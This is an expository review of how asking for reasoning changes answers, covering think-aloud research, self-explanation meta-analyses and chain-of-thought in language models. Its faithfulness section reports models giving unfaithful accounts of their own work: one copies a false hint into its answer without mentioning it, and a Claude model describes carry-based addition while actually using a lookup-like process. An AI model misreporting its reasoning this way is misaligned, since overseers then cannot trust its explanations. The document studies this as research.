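# Reactivity of verbalization: how asking for reasoning changes answers in people and language models

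## What it means for a request for reasoning to change the answer

Reactivity of verbalization occurs when asking people to put their thinking into words changes how well they perform a task or how they go about it. It matters to psychologists, who use spoken reports as data on thought, and to educational testers, who ask students to talk through exam questions. A related problem arises with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users and researchers often ask a model for step-by-step reasoning and then read it as an account of how the model reaches its answers. In both cases, the request can change the answer that the reasoning was supposed to explain. Explaining requires people to produce thoughts that the task alone would not have called for, while a model that writes out steps performs extra computation.

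### One item, answered five ways

A person can multiply 24 by 36 silently and report only the result, 864, or think aloud, which means saying whatever comes to mind during the task without explaining or justifying it. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend this problem as a warm-up exercise and give examples of the speech it produces, such as "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see," and "seven twenty." Anyone doing the same calculation can follow these fragments. Six times 4 is 24, so the person carries the 2. Six times 2, plus the carried 2, is 14, which makes 144. Thirty times 24 is 720, and 144 plus 720 is 864.

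Finally, the person can explain each step to a listener: "I split 36 into 30 and 6, because round numbers are easier to multiply by." This is a directed report, a verbal report that must include specified content, in this case reasons. Ericsson and Simon hold that thinking aloud doesn't change the sequence of thoughts, whereas explaining adds thoughts and pushes people toward orderly methods that are easier to communicate. Someone who would silently have taken 25 × 36 = 900 and subtracted 36 may use the schoolbook method instead when asked for reasons.

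A language model answers the item by predicting one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a few digits. The model computes how likely each possible token is to come next, given the text so far. The program running the model picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The calculation depends on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers that developers set by training and that stay fixed while people use the model.

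If the prompt asks only for the product of 24 and 36, the model gives a direct answer, writing "864" with no reasoning before it. If the prompt asks for steps, the model may first write that 24 × 30 = 720, that 24 × 6 = 144 and that the sum is 864. Text like this before the final answer is called a chain of thought. When researchers study the chain of thought from a particular run as a record, it is called a reasoning trace. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a critique of the field's terminology, points out that "reasoning" in this usage amounts to producing intermediate text before the solution, which is less than the word suggests.

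Developers now also train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, these chains are much longer than those of ordinary models and include some self-correction. Many reasoning models have a thinking switch, a setting that turns the reasoning on or off, or limits its length, without changing the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a separately trained relative can mix the effect of the written reasoning with the effect of different training. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing the switch on a single model. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) uses a cap on reasoning length to vary deliberation. The cap controlled deliberation less directly than the software interface suggests, so the study measured how much reasoning the models actually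 used.

Of the five runs, only the two spoken reports and the chain of thought contain words about the solution, and at best each describes the run that produced it. Readers often want to know how the silent person solved the problem or how the model reached its direct answer. Whether the words also apply to those runs depends on what effect the request for reasoning had.

### Reactivity and veridicality

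Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, distinguish two ways a verbal report can mislead. A report is reactive if verbalizing changes the primary process, which is how the person would have solved the problem without verbalizing. The change may alter the outcome or only prolong the work. A report is nonveridical if it does not accurately reflect the process that took place, either because it omits thoughts that occurred or because it includes thoughts that did not. Russo and colleagues consider invented thoughts usually more serious than omitted ones, because they are analyzed as if they were real.

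A report can have either of these failings without the other. Suppose the person would have used 25 × 36 if working silently, but switches to the schoolbook method in order to explain it, and then describes that method correctly. The report is veridical but reactive. If the person instead keeps the shortcut, works at the usual speed, and mutters only "nine hundred" before giving the answer, the solving is unchanged but the subtraction is missing from the record. Ericsson and Simon accept such omissions, describing think-aloud speech as often a relatively incomplete record of the knowledge and processes behind a performance.

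Russo and colleagues take reactivity first because there is little point in checking a report's accuracy, or veridicality, if speaking has already changed the thing reported. This order is also practical, because veridicality is nearly impossible to test without a second, simultaneous source of data on the process. Eye movements and the visible moves in a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi provide such data, but neither is as detailed as speech.

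Psychologists also use the word reactivity more broadly. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, apply it whenever people change their behavior or performance in response to being measured or observed. They call the effect positive when performance improves and negative when it declines. Some researchers have deliberately used measurement to reduce smoking and increase exercise.

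Researchers disagree about how far reactivity can be avoided. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which collects people's notes on what they were thinking during chatbot conversations, treats it as unavoidable because anyone who reports a thought knows that somebody is observing. The project therefore labels its data "thoughts-as-reported" rather than "thoughts-as-occurred." The label is sensible, but the argument for it is incomplete, because awareness of an observer need not change how a person multiplies 24 by 36. Ericsson and Simon maintain that proper think-aloud instructions leave the sequence of thoughts unchanged, but experiments have to settle whether they are right for a given task.

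### Faithfulness, and the run without a trace

For models, the counterpart of veridicality is faithfulness, which is how accurately the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer in that same run. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into four criteria and illustrates them with a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

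- **Causal relevance.** The steps must matter to the result. If one can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion must come from the stated reasoning. If the prompt contains the false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm, a model may copy 32 into its last step and never mention the hint.
- **Completeness.** The text must disclose every critical cause of the answer, though it need not match the internal computation one to one.
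- **Soundness.** The reasoning must meet the appropriate standards, such as logical correctness.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three criteria. Barez and colleagues say that it is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then count all four criteria as jointly necessary. If the question is only whether a description is accurate, soundness can be dropped, because a description of faulty reasoning can still be accurate.

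Suppose a trace passes because every step mattered, the answer followed from the steps, and nothing important is missing. It is then a good account of the run in which the model wrote it, but it may still give no information about how the model answers directly. The model reads its own earlier tokens as it writes, so the written steps can help produce the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of this, including components that read back "Step 4" in order to write "Step 5." In a direct answer, the model must do any intermediate work in its hidden activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The same paper describes experiments in which early layers identify an intermediate fact and later layers use it, with nothing written down. A request for steps can displace this silent process.

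*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested six models on counting problems, which they answered immediately and, in the five models with a reasoning mode, also after reasoning. Reasoning raised the counting capacity of two related models by 64% and 113%, left two others unchanged, and lowered that of another by 40%. In its traces, the model that got worse lists the items, rejects its total, recounts in groups, and loops until it reaches the token limit. The study concludes that the model's written procedure was worse than the silent one it replaced. Even if the traces were accurate, they would not show how the same model counted better without them.

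Asking for an explanation only after the direct answer has been given keeps the request from changing that answer, but the explanation may still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues report an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who examined the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on sums such as 36 + 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table, with components for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60." When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and left out the lookup.

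### Why testers ask people to talk

Testers collect verbal reports because scores reveal little about how people arrive at their answers. The Carnegie Foundation's essay *The Think-Aloud Protocol* discusses a multiple-choice algebra item that more than half of the students could not solve, although it requires only simple addition and knowing the difference between odd and even integers. A test company can have data on thousands of such items, but for each one it has only a count of how many students chose each option. The company can't tell from these counts what the students misunderstood.

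How people solve test items bears directly on validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. The main American guidance is the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. It lists response processes as one source of validity evidence, alongside others such as the content of the test. Response-process evidence shows that test-takers solve items by the processes the test is meant to measure. Developers of a mathematical reasoning test, for example, need to know whether students reason about the material or apply a memorized procedure that happens to fit the items. *Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014) reviews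 the methods for finding out, which include talking to test-takers and recording their eye movements or response times. Some tests don't need such evidence, because their users care only whether a person can get the problem right, not how they do it.

Reactivity particularly threatens this use of verbal reports. For example, twenty students might explain their work in a laboratory and reason from principles because they must give reasons, while twenty thousand others take the same test in silence and apply a drilled procedure. The twenty reports may be entirely accurate, but they describe reasoning that the other students didn't use, so a developer who relied on them would draw the wrong conclusion about the twenty thousand scores.

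Psychometricians have begun to apply this kind of analysis to models. In *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026) study Q-matrices, tables that show which skills each test item requires. Experts normally draw these up, often with the help of think-aloud reports. Zhang and colleagues had four models solve fraction problems such as 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 step by step and label each step with the skill it used. One skill in this problem is borrowing from the whole number, which is necessary because 4/12 is smaller than 7/12. In a second workflow, the models filled in the whole table at once, with no steps. The tables built from the traces varied more from run to run and had a mean overlap of .809 with the expert table, compared with .877 for the tables filled in directly.

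The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because solving and labeling an item is a different task from filling in a table, and the expert table is itself a judgment. But it does mean that inspecting a model's traces is not enough to establish that the table it produces directly is reliable. Zhang and colleagues treat a trace as a claim to check against outside criteria, as careful testers do with what a student says.

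### Accuracy and response time

To detect reactivity, an experimenter needs a silent control, which is a group or condition that does the same task without being asked to speak. Russo and colleagues note that no perfectly valid and detailed record of the solving process exists, so researchers usually compare the two conditions on accuracy and response time. A difference in accuracy is more worrying because it suggests a fundamental change in the process. Longer times are seldom serious, because few theories predict the timing of tasks that last more than a few seconds. With models, the direct answer serves as the silent control, and the number of tokens can roughly stand in for time.

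Accuracy can stay the same even when a request for reasoning changes the process, because a different method can reach the same answers and new errors on some items can cancel new successes on others. Opposite effects can also cancel across people. Double and Birney describe an experiment in which participants rated their confidence while working on reasoning problems. The ratings helped people with high confidence in their own reasoning and hurt people with low confidence, even after the analysis controlled for ability. An average over the whole group could have hidden both effects.

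For models, the item-by-item change between two conditions is called answer switching, and it can be large even when average accuracy is equal. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) compares two ways of getting an answer without reasoning. One keeps the study's usual prompt but cuts the reasoning to nothing, and the other uses a separate prompt that asks for an answer with no reasoning trace. Average accuracy was similar, but according to the paper, this does not establish that the two methods agree on individual questions.

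## Why voicing a thought should differ from explaining it

Ericsson and Simon developed their account of thinking aloud when many psychologists distrusted verbal reports. Behaviorists had dismissed introspection, in which people observe and describe their own mental processes, as worthless for verifying a theory. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) pointed out that psychologists were inconsistent about which verbal responses they rejected. In a concept-learning experiment, researchers treated a participant's "yes" or "no" as hard data. But if the participant said they were testing the idea "small yellow circle," researchers had no clear principle for deciding whether this was data or introspection.

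### Nisbett and Wilson's challenge

The best-known attack on verbal reports, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), had appeared three years earlier. It argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, choices and solutions, and that when they explain why they did something, they draw on a theory about what would plausibly cause such behavior. The explanation is correct if the theory happens to fit the case.

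In one study, 52 passersby chose the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent, among other things. Memorizing the pairs doubled the average frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide," from 10% to 20%. Most students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

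Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help them. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

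Nisbett and Wilson argued that even a correct explanation does not demonstrate introspection if an outsider could have guessed it from a description of the situation. Nisbett and Bellows had participants make four judgments about a person and report what had influenced each one. Their average reports correlated between .77 and .99 with observers' guesses. For three of the four judgments, the reports had little or no positive correlation with the actual influences. But these correlations compare group averages, so they can't show whether individuals knew something about their own judgments that the observers didn't.

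Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their challenge. They accepted that people know what they are paying attention to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. They had also questioned people only after the response, and never interrupted a process under way. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but add that no empirical research program had continued its work.

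### What a person has available to report

Ericsson and Simon start from a simple model of memory. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time, while long-term memory holds far more but is slower to store and retrieve information. Any report of a thought process must draw on one of these stores. People who talk while working can report what is in short-term memory, but people who answer questions later must retrieve whatever reached long-term memory, and they may retrieve something similar by mistake or fill a gap by inference.

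The model also implies that some steps will never appear in a report. When an adult adds 3 and 4, short-term memory may contain "3," "4," "plus" and "7," but the sum comes straight from long-term memory, so there are no intermediate steps to describe. Multiplying 17 by 45 does involve intermediate steps that a person could describe. Ericsson and Simon's list of what the person might attend to includes the 7, the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and the result, 765.

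### One multiplication at three levels

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by what must happen between attending to something and saying it. The invented spoken lines below illustrate each level for someone multiplying 17 by 45.

At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person only has to say it aloud. Someone who does arithmetic in inner speech might say, "Seven fives, thirty-five, carry three… thirty-one… three fifteen… four fifty… seven sixty-five."

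At Level 2, the person is attending to something nonverbal and has to find words for it. Someone who pictures the calculation written on paper might say, "Three one five on top… four five under it, one over to the left… five, six, seven… seven sixty-five." The phrases "on top" and "one over to the left" describe positions the person was already picturing.

At Level 3, the person must select, retrieve or work out something to report it. If the experimenter wants reasons, the same person might say: "I'll split seventeen into ten and seven, because tens are easy. That's four fifty. Then seven forty-fives. I could double three times and take one off, but I'll do it the normal way. Three fifteen." In the earlier versions, the person multiplied by 7 first and never considered doubling, so asking for reasons changed both the order of the steps and the methods considered. Level 3 also includes filtering.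 For example, drivers who must report every traffic hazard they notice have to keep checking whether what they see is a hazard.

The levels lead to different predictions about performance, compared with doing the same task silently.

| Level | Sequence of thoughts | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: saying what is already in words | Same | Same | Same |
| 2: putting a nonverbal thought into words | Largely the same | Largely the same | May be longer |
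| 3: selecting or producing something to report | Likely to change if the person would not otherwise have attended to that content | May rise or fall | May be longer |

In 1980, Ericsson and Simon did not specify whether Level 3 verbalization would help or hurt performance. In their later article on everyday thinking, they report that explaining often changes performance and mostly improves it.

Some of the experiments that Ericsson and Simon reviewed help separate the effect of speaking from the effect of producing reasons. In a 1962 study by Gagné and Smith, people practiced the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for every move solved the practice problems in fewer moves and did much better on a harder problem afterward. Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment in 1971 but had some participants state their reasons silently.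 This group did as well as the group that spoke, and both needed fewer moves than a control group that gave no reasons. The benefit therefore seems to come from thinking of reasons, whether or not people say them aloud.

A 1973 experiment by Karpf illustrates the Level 2 prediction. Participants had to work out which feature, such as size or color, distinguished the correct letter in each pair. The 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer.

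### What the experimenter's words add

A correct think-aloud instruction requires people to speak but doesn't specify what they should say. Participants in *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving*, a 2023 study, were told that talking aloud did not mean "extra thinking, different thinking, or filtering what you say," and then practiced on multiplication problems. If people follow such an instruction, their only additional work is to speak and, where necessary, to put nonverbal thoughts into words.

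If a participant falls silent, the experimenter may say "keep talking," as Hertzum and Holmegaard did in a code-breaking experiment (*Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, 2013). This reminder encourages the person to resume without suggesting what to say. Even so, Russo and colleagues recommend using prompts sparingly, because prompts make the record more complete at the risk of disturbing the task. People often go quiet when a problem is taking all their attention, which is a bad time to interrupt them.

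Answering "Why did you do that?" requires giving a cause. Someone who started with the 7 out of habit may never have had a reason in short-term memory, and so has to infer one, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants apparently did. Ericsson and Simon note that a request for specific information can also hint at what matters in the task. A question asked after one test item can therefore affect later ones, because people may work differently to have the information ready.

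Leading questions also produce weaker evidence. A student who answers "yes" to "Did you work out seven times forty-five?" may just be agreeing, whereas an unprompted "three fifteen" is harder to explain unless the student calculated it.

To classify a study, a reader needs to know what instructions the participants received, because the name of the method doesn't show which of these requests the experimenter made. Hertzum and Holmegaard point out that people who test websites and software often use the term "thinking aloud" for sessions in which they also ask users about their feelings and reasons.

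### Where the theory stops offering assurance

Even simply voicing thoughts may disrupt a task that places a heavy load on memory. To add three three-digit numbers mentally, people must remember the carry and the digits already found while they work on the next column. In a passage from their 1984 book that Russo and colleagues quote, Ericsson and Simon expect talking to disrupt such tasks because it interrupts the silent rehearsal that keeps partial results in mind. People who keep talking may lose a digit, while going quiet can protect the calculation but leaves a gap in the record.

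The Level 2 prediction assumes that words come fairly easily, as they do for "large black A." When an image is hard to describe, Ericsson and Simon accept that describing it may change how the person solves the problem, as well as slowing them down. Researchers still dispute how much Level 2 verbalization changes thinking. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite an experiment by Gilhooly and colleagues in which talking reduced the number of spatial problems people solved but not the number of verbal ones. Verbal overshadowing is a possible explanation, though Ericsson attributes that effect to instructions that demand detailed descriptions.

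People can report little about automatic processes. Recognizing a familiar face or word may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and only the result reaches short-term memory. Practice can also make a skill automatic when it once required deliberate steps. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which typically makes it run about ten times faster but hides its intermediate results. An expert's think-aloud record may therefore be sketchy even though talking has not affected performance. Asking the expert to explain is more likely to change performance. In a study of psychologists making clinical judgments, those who had to explain took two or three times as long and appeared to weigh the information differently.

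The theory also barely covers emotion. In *Protocol Analysis*, the revised edition of their 1984 book, Ericsson and Simon (1993) exclude feelings from the thoughts they consider, as Hertzum and Holmegaard note.

### The answer to Nisbett and Wilson

Ericsson and Simon argue that their model predicts most of the failures Nisbett and Wilson collected, because the questions asked for information that was not in memory or was hard to retrieve. For example, experimenters told participants they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked them why. To answer, participants would have had to compare themselves with people whose thoughts they had no access to. Other participants had to say how a story would have affected them without a certain passage, although they had never read that version. In many studies, enough time had passed for the relevant thoughts to leave short-term memory.

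In Maier's experiment, everyone who described reaching the pendulum solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who left it out said the solution had come to them all at once, which fits the idea that the hint passed through short-term memory too briefly for them to report it.

This reply is a good defense of thinking aloud, which relies mainly on the intermediate results that Nisbett and Wilson agreed people could report. It is less convincing about why Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave wrong answers. Ericsson and Simon acknowledged that the original studies contained little evidence about what people had attended to, so they could only speculate without new experiments. Their reply also doesn't make answers to "why" questions more trustworthy. A think-aloud record might show that a student found 315 before 450, but the tester would still have to infer why the student worked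 in that order.

### Whether the theory is circular

The theory would be circular if researchers used the results to decide the level of a report. Suppose people who think aloud do worse than a silent control group. A defender of the theory could say that they must have started explaining themselves, so their reports were Level 3. If defenders explained every such result this way, the claim that thinking aloud leaves performance unchanged would be true by definition.

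Some of Ericsson and Simon's own reasoning gives grounds for this suspicion. They call their project a bootstrap operation because they need a model to interpret verbal reports and then use those reports to test the model. They also suggest using the size of an effect as a clue to how people perform the task. In Ericsson's study of a sliding-tile puzzle, people who thought aloud made more moves on the early problems than people who worked silently. Ericsson and Simon attribute this to other differences between the conditions, such as the silent group typing its moves into a computer. They may be right, but the experiment could not show whether they are.

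Before looking at the results, researchers should classify the instructions and decide whether the task falls within the theory's limits. "Say whatever you are thinking" is a think-aloud instruction, and "give a reason for each move" is a Level 3 instruction, regardless of the scores. If plain thinking aloud then regularly changed accuracy on tasks within those limits, the theory would be wrong. According to Double and Birney, a 2011 meta-analysis sorted studies in this way, by whether the procedure required additional information.

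When a Level 3 instruction has no effect, it is harder to say whether the result counts against the theory. In a 1974 experiment by Brehmer, participants made predictions from a simple cue, and describing the rule they were using had no significant effect on their performance. Ericsson and Simon suggested that participants were probably working out the rule consciously anyway, so describing it required no extra thought. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. Researchers could test it by having another group think aloud while doing the task. If that group never mentions a rule unprompted, describing one probably does require extra thought, and the theory predicts a change in performance. Ericsson and Simon acknowledged that they had little evidence of this kind for such tasks.

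Russo and colleagues tested the theory more fairly by setting out what it predicted for four tasks. Thinking aloud should at most slow people down on anagrams and on choosing the better of two gambles. It might also affect accuracy on mental addition, because of the memory load, and on Raven's matrices, because people completing a pattern of figures must put images into words. As expected, thinking aloud slowed people down on anagrams and made them less accurate on addition. But it also made them more accurate on the gambles, and it had no significant effect on accuracy or time on Raven's matrices.

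The gambles result counts against the theory, so the theory is not circular. The result for Raven's matrices is less informative because the theory predicted only that performance might change, which is compatible with no change. Russo and colleagues suggest that people may have worked harder on the gambles because they knew others would hear their mistakes. The three levels do not cover this possibility because they classify what a person has to report, not how a listener affects effort. Russo and colleagues concluded that the theory could not yet replace an empirical check.

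## What the meta-analyses found on accuracy and time

Russo and colleagues tested only four tasks, too few to show whether thinking aloud generally changes accuracy. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The main meta-analysis on verbal reports is Fox, Ericsson and Best's *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011). It covers 94 comparisons between people who spoke during a task and people who did the same task silently, with nearly 3,500 participants in all.

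Fox and colleagues analyzed thinking aloud separately from procedures that asked for additional information. Thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of r = −.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than silent controls. Most of the procedures also made people slower.

### How small the average effect is

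Here r is the correlation between thinking aloud and doing well, on a scale from −1 to 1. If half the participants think aloud, half work silently, and about half of everyone solves the problem, r equals the think-aloud group's success rate minus the silent group's. An r of −.03 then means that about 48.5% of those who think aloud succeed, compared with 51.5% of those who don't. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, this is a loss of about one point.

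A rough calculation suggests that the average effect is indistinguishable from zero because it is small, not because there are too few data to detect it. If all 3,500 people had taken part in a single experiment on thinking aloud, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −.06 to 0, so the loss would be at most about six percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because some participants were explaining or describing rather than just thinking aloud, and because effects differ between tasks. Even so, thinking aloud is unlikely to do much harm on average.

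The individual experiments are much weaker evidence. The comparisons averaged about 37 people, with 18 or 19 per group, and an experiment of that size would detect an effect of half a standard deviation only about one time in three. A single small study's report that thinking aloud "had no significant effect" is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

### What an average near zero can hide

Opposite effects can cancel across tasks, just as they can across people. For example, Russo and colleagues' results for gambles and mental addition would partly offset each other in an average. A test developer who needs to know the effect on a particular test can't get it from the average.

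Fox and colleagues checked whether a task was mainly visual, one likely source of such differences. Putting images into words should take more work than voicing inner speech, but thinking aloud still had no reliable effect after they controlled for this. Other differences may matter, such as memory load or participants' age. A year earlier, Fox and Charness had found one exception in an experiment where thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on one reasoning test but not younger adults'.

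Unpublished experiments could also bias the average, though it is hard to say in which direction. Journals may prefer the surprising result that talking changes performance. But researchers who rely on think-aloud reports have a reason to hope for no effect, and may drop a pilot study that finds one.

Ericsson had helped write the theory that the meta-analysis tested, so it matters how much he and his coauthors could influence the outcome. Classifying studies by their instructions limits that influence only if whoever classifies them ignores the results and relies on the published procedure rather than the study's own label.

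### Language learners and website users

Researchers who study second-language learning have also tested whether speaking changes performance, because they worry that a person already struggling with a foreign text can't spare the attention to talk. They distinguish nonmetalinguistic reports, in which learners only voice their thoughts, from metalinguistic reports, in which learners must also give reasons, for instance about the grammar.

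Bowles and Leow compared both kinds of report with a silent control among advanced learners of Spanish, who read a text containing a particular sentence structure. Neither kind significantly changed how well the learners understood the text or produced the structure in writing, whether in examples they had seen or in new ones. Leow and Morgan-Short had earlier found the same for beginners giving nonmetalinguistic reports.

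Explaining generally improves performance, but learners who gave metalinguistic reports understood the text less well than those who only voiced their thoughts. Neither group differed reliably from the silent group. Thinking about grammar may have taken attention away from the meaning of the text. If so, explaining helps only when it concerns what the test measures.

Bowles later combined this research in a book-length meta-analysis, *The Think-Aloud Controversy in Second Language Research* (2010), and concluded that reactivity depends on factors such as the type of report and the task. A more recent paper, *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research*, concludes that think-aloud reports and eye-tracking can both have subtle but not serious effects, which researchers can minimize. That conclusion comes from three qualitative studies, so it is weaker evidence than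 a comparison with silent controls.

In ten experiments, the firm MeasuringU randomly assigned people to think aloud or stay silent while they attempted one task on a travel, real estate or restaurant website. It checked the videos to confirm that the think-aloud group was talking. The final sample was 423 people. Tasks took about 20% longer on average when people thought aloud, while the other measures changed little. No moderator was present to slow participants down by asking questions.

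Extra time matters most when a test has a time limit. Someone who needs two minutes per item can just finish a 30-item test in 60 minutes. If thinking aloud adds 20% to the time per item, they will finish only 25 items. Their score would fall even if talking didn't change any individual answer, which is a good reason to remove time limits when collecting think-aloud reports.

MeasuringU also found that thinking aloud tended to double the dropout rate, which makes it harder to interpret equal performance between the talking and silent groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but uneven dropout can make them differ. If the people who find talking most disruptive quit, those who remain may do as well as the silent group, even though talking would have hurt many of those who left. Experimenters can check for this by reporting how many people left each group and how the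 dropouts from each compared on measures taken beforehand.

Careful practice may help people think aloud without explaining their thoughts. During the multiplication practice in *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving*, the experimenter told people who were talking properly that this was "exactly right" and reminded others to say their thoughts out loud. The scripted comments included no instructions on how to multiply and no questions about why people had chosen a method.

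### Why explaining helps

The most detailed evidence on explanation comes from education research on self-explanation, in which learners explain new material to themselves. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, presents a meta-analysis that she and her colleagues first published in 2018. It covers 69 effects from 64 research reports, with 5,917 participants. Each study compared learners who were asked to explain with learners who were not. Bisra excluded studies where the experimenter reminded people to keep talking, because such reminders suggest thinking aloud.

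The average effect was g = .55, with a 95% confidence interval from .45 to .65. Here g is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. At .55, the average learner who explained would outscore about 71% of those who did not. On the same scale, Fox and colleagues' result for thinking aloud is about −.06.

These two figures measure different things. Fox and colleagues looked at performance on the task people were doing while they spoke. Most self-explanation studies ask people to explain while they learn and then test what they have learned. Their gain of half a standard deviation is therefore more relevant to later questions than to the question being explained.

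They also help explain how a request for reasons changes thinking. A student who reads that a heart valve opens in only one direction may accept this and move on. If asked to explain it, the student must consider what would happen otherwise, and may work out something the text didn't say, that the valve stops blood from flowing back when the heart squeezes. If the student can't think of a reason, the attempt exposes a gap, and the student can reread the passage or correct a mistaken idea about how blood flows.

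In early studies that Bisra reviews, better learners explained more to themselves without being asked. Renkl found that successful students tended either to predict the next step of a worked problem or to identify what each step was meant to achieve. But this doesn't show that explaining caused their success, because students who already understand the material can explain it more easily. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding which students are prompted to explain. Lin and Atkinson, for example, showed college students pictures and animations of the cardiovascular system. Some students got a box in which to answer questions, such as how the blood vessels work, while others got an empty box for notes. The students who answered the questions did better on a 20-item multiple-choice test.

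In six studies, students who produced their own explanations did better than students who were given one (g = .35), even though students' own explanations can be wrong. Producing an explanation therefore seems to do more than supply information that the lesson left out. The advantage over students who received no additional explanation was larger (g = .67), which suggests that the information also matters.

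Another possibility is that the prompts give hints. A student who is asked how a valve works can infer that the valve is important. Bisra tested this indirectly in an online experiment with 126 people, who read passages with prompts about specific content, with general prompts that could fit any passage, or with no prompts. Those given general prompts did best on short-answer questions, and hints about the content can't explain that advantage because the general prompts contained none.

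The kind of explanation requested may also matter. Prompts to define or elaborate a concept had an average effect of .87, compared with .42 for prompts to justify one's own choice or decision. Prompts to explain one's planning or performance had an effect of .19, which was not reliably different from zero, but only three studies used them. Asking students to justify a test answer is closer to asking them to justify a choice than to define a concept. The studies also differed in their materials and tests, so the prompts may not account for all of these differences.

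Delaying explanations did not eliminate their effect, which was still .57 in eight studies where learners explained only after they had finished studying the material. Testers are therefore safer asking for all reasons at the end of the test than after each item.

The effects varied more than chance would produce. Q, a measure of how much studies disagree, would be about 68 (the number of effects minus one) if chance alone were at work, but it was 196.63. The excess is 65% of the total, so about two-thirds of the variation reflects real differences between studies. A rough calculation from Bisra's figures puts 95% of the true effects between about −.1 and 1.2. On that estimate, asking for explanations would do harm in about one study in twenty.

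Bisra also estimated how many unpublished studies with no effect would undermine the result. Adding 6,028 would make the average statistically nonsignificant, and adding 274 would bring it below .1. These numbers are reassuring about whether the effect exists, but less so about its size. The calculation is based on missing studies that average no effect, but some may have found harm, and far fewer missing studies could still have inflated the estimate of .55.

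### How much of the gain is extra time

Explaining takes time, and students might have learned as much by spending that time another way. In an experiment by Chi and colleagues, eighth graders who explained each line of a text about the circulatory system learned more than those who read each line twice. But the students who explained also spent almost twice as long on the text, about an hour more. Students who needed longer could return for another session, so some may also have benefited from spreading their study over time.

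Bisra sorted the studies by what the comparison group did and by whether explaining took longer. The table leaves out 15 effects from studies with mixed comparison groups and one from a study whose comparison group took longer.

| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others received no additional explanation | 41 | .67 | .52 to .83 |
| Others received a ready-made explanation | 6 | .35 | .18 to .53 |
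| Others used another study technique | 7 | .30 | .13 to .48 |
| Explaining took longer | 16 | .72 | .49 to .96 |
| Both groups took about the same time | 5 | .41 | .17 to .65 |
| Study did not compare times | 47 | .51 | .40 to .62 |

The effect falls from .72 to .41 when both groups spend the same time, so extra time may account for a little over 40% of the gain. This estimate is very uncertain because only five studies had equal times. The difference of .31 has a 95% interval of roughly −.03 to .65, so extra time could account for none of the gain or nearly all of it. Bisra also found no statistically reliable difference between studies with equal and unequal times.

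Explaining also had a smaller advantage when the other group used a different study technique, only about .30, which is less than half its advantage over students who received nothing extra. A fairer test is to give the other group enough extra practice to match the time spent explaining. McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson did this with elementary school children learning mathematics and found little difference between explaining and solving additional problems.

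Extra time probably explains a substantial part of the benefit, but not all of it. The five studies with equal times still found a clear advantage for explaining, though McEldoon and colleagues found that it doesn't always beat practice. To make more precise estimates, researchers will need to record how long each group works, which most studies in the meta-analysis didn't report.

### Rating one's own memory and confidence

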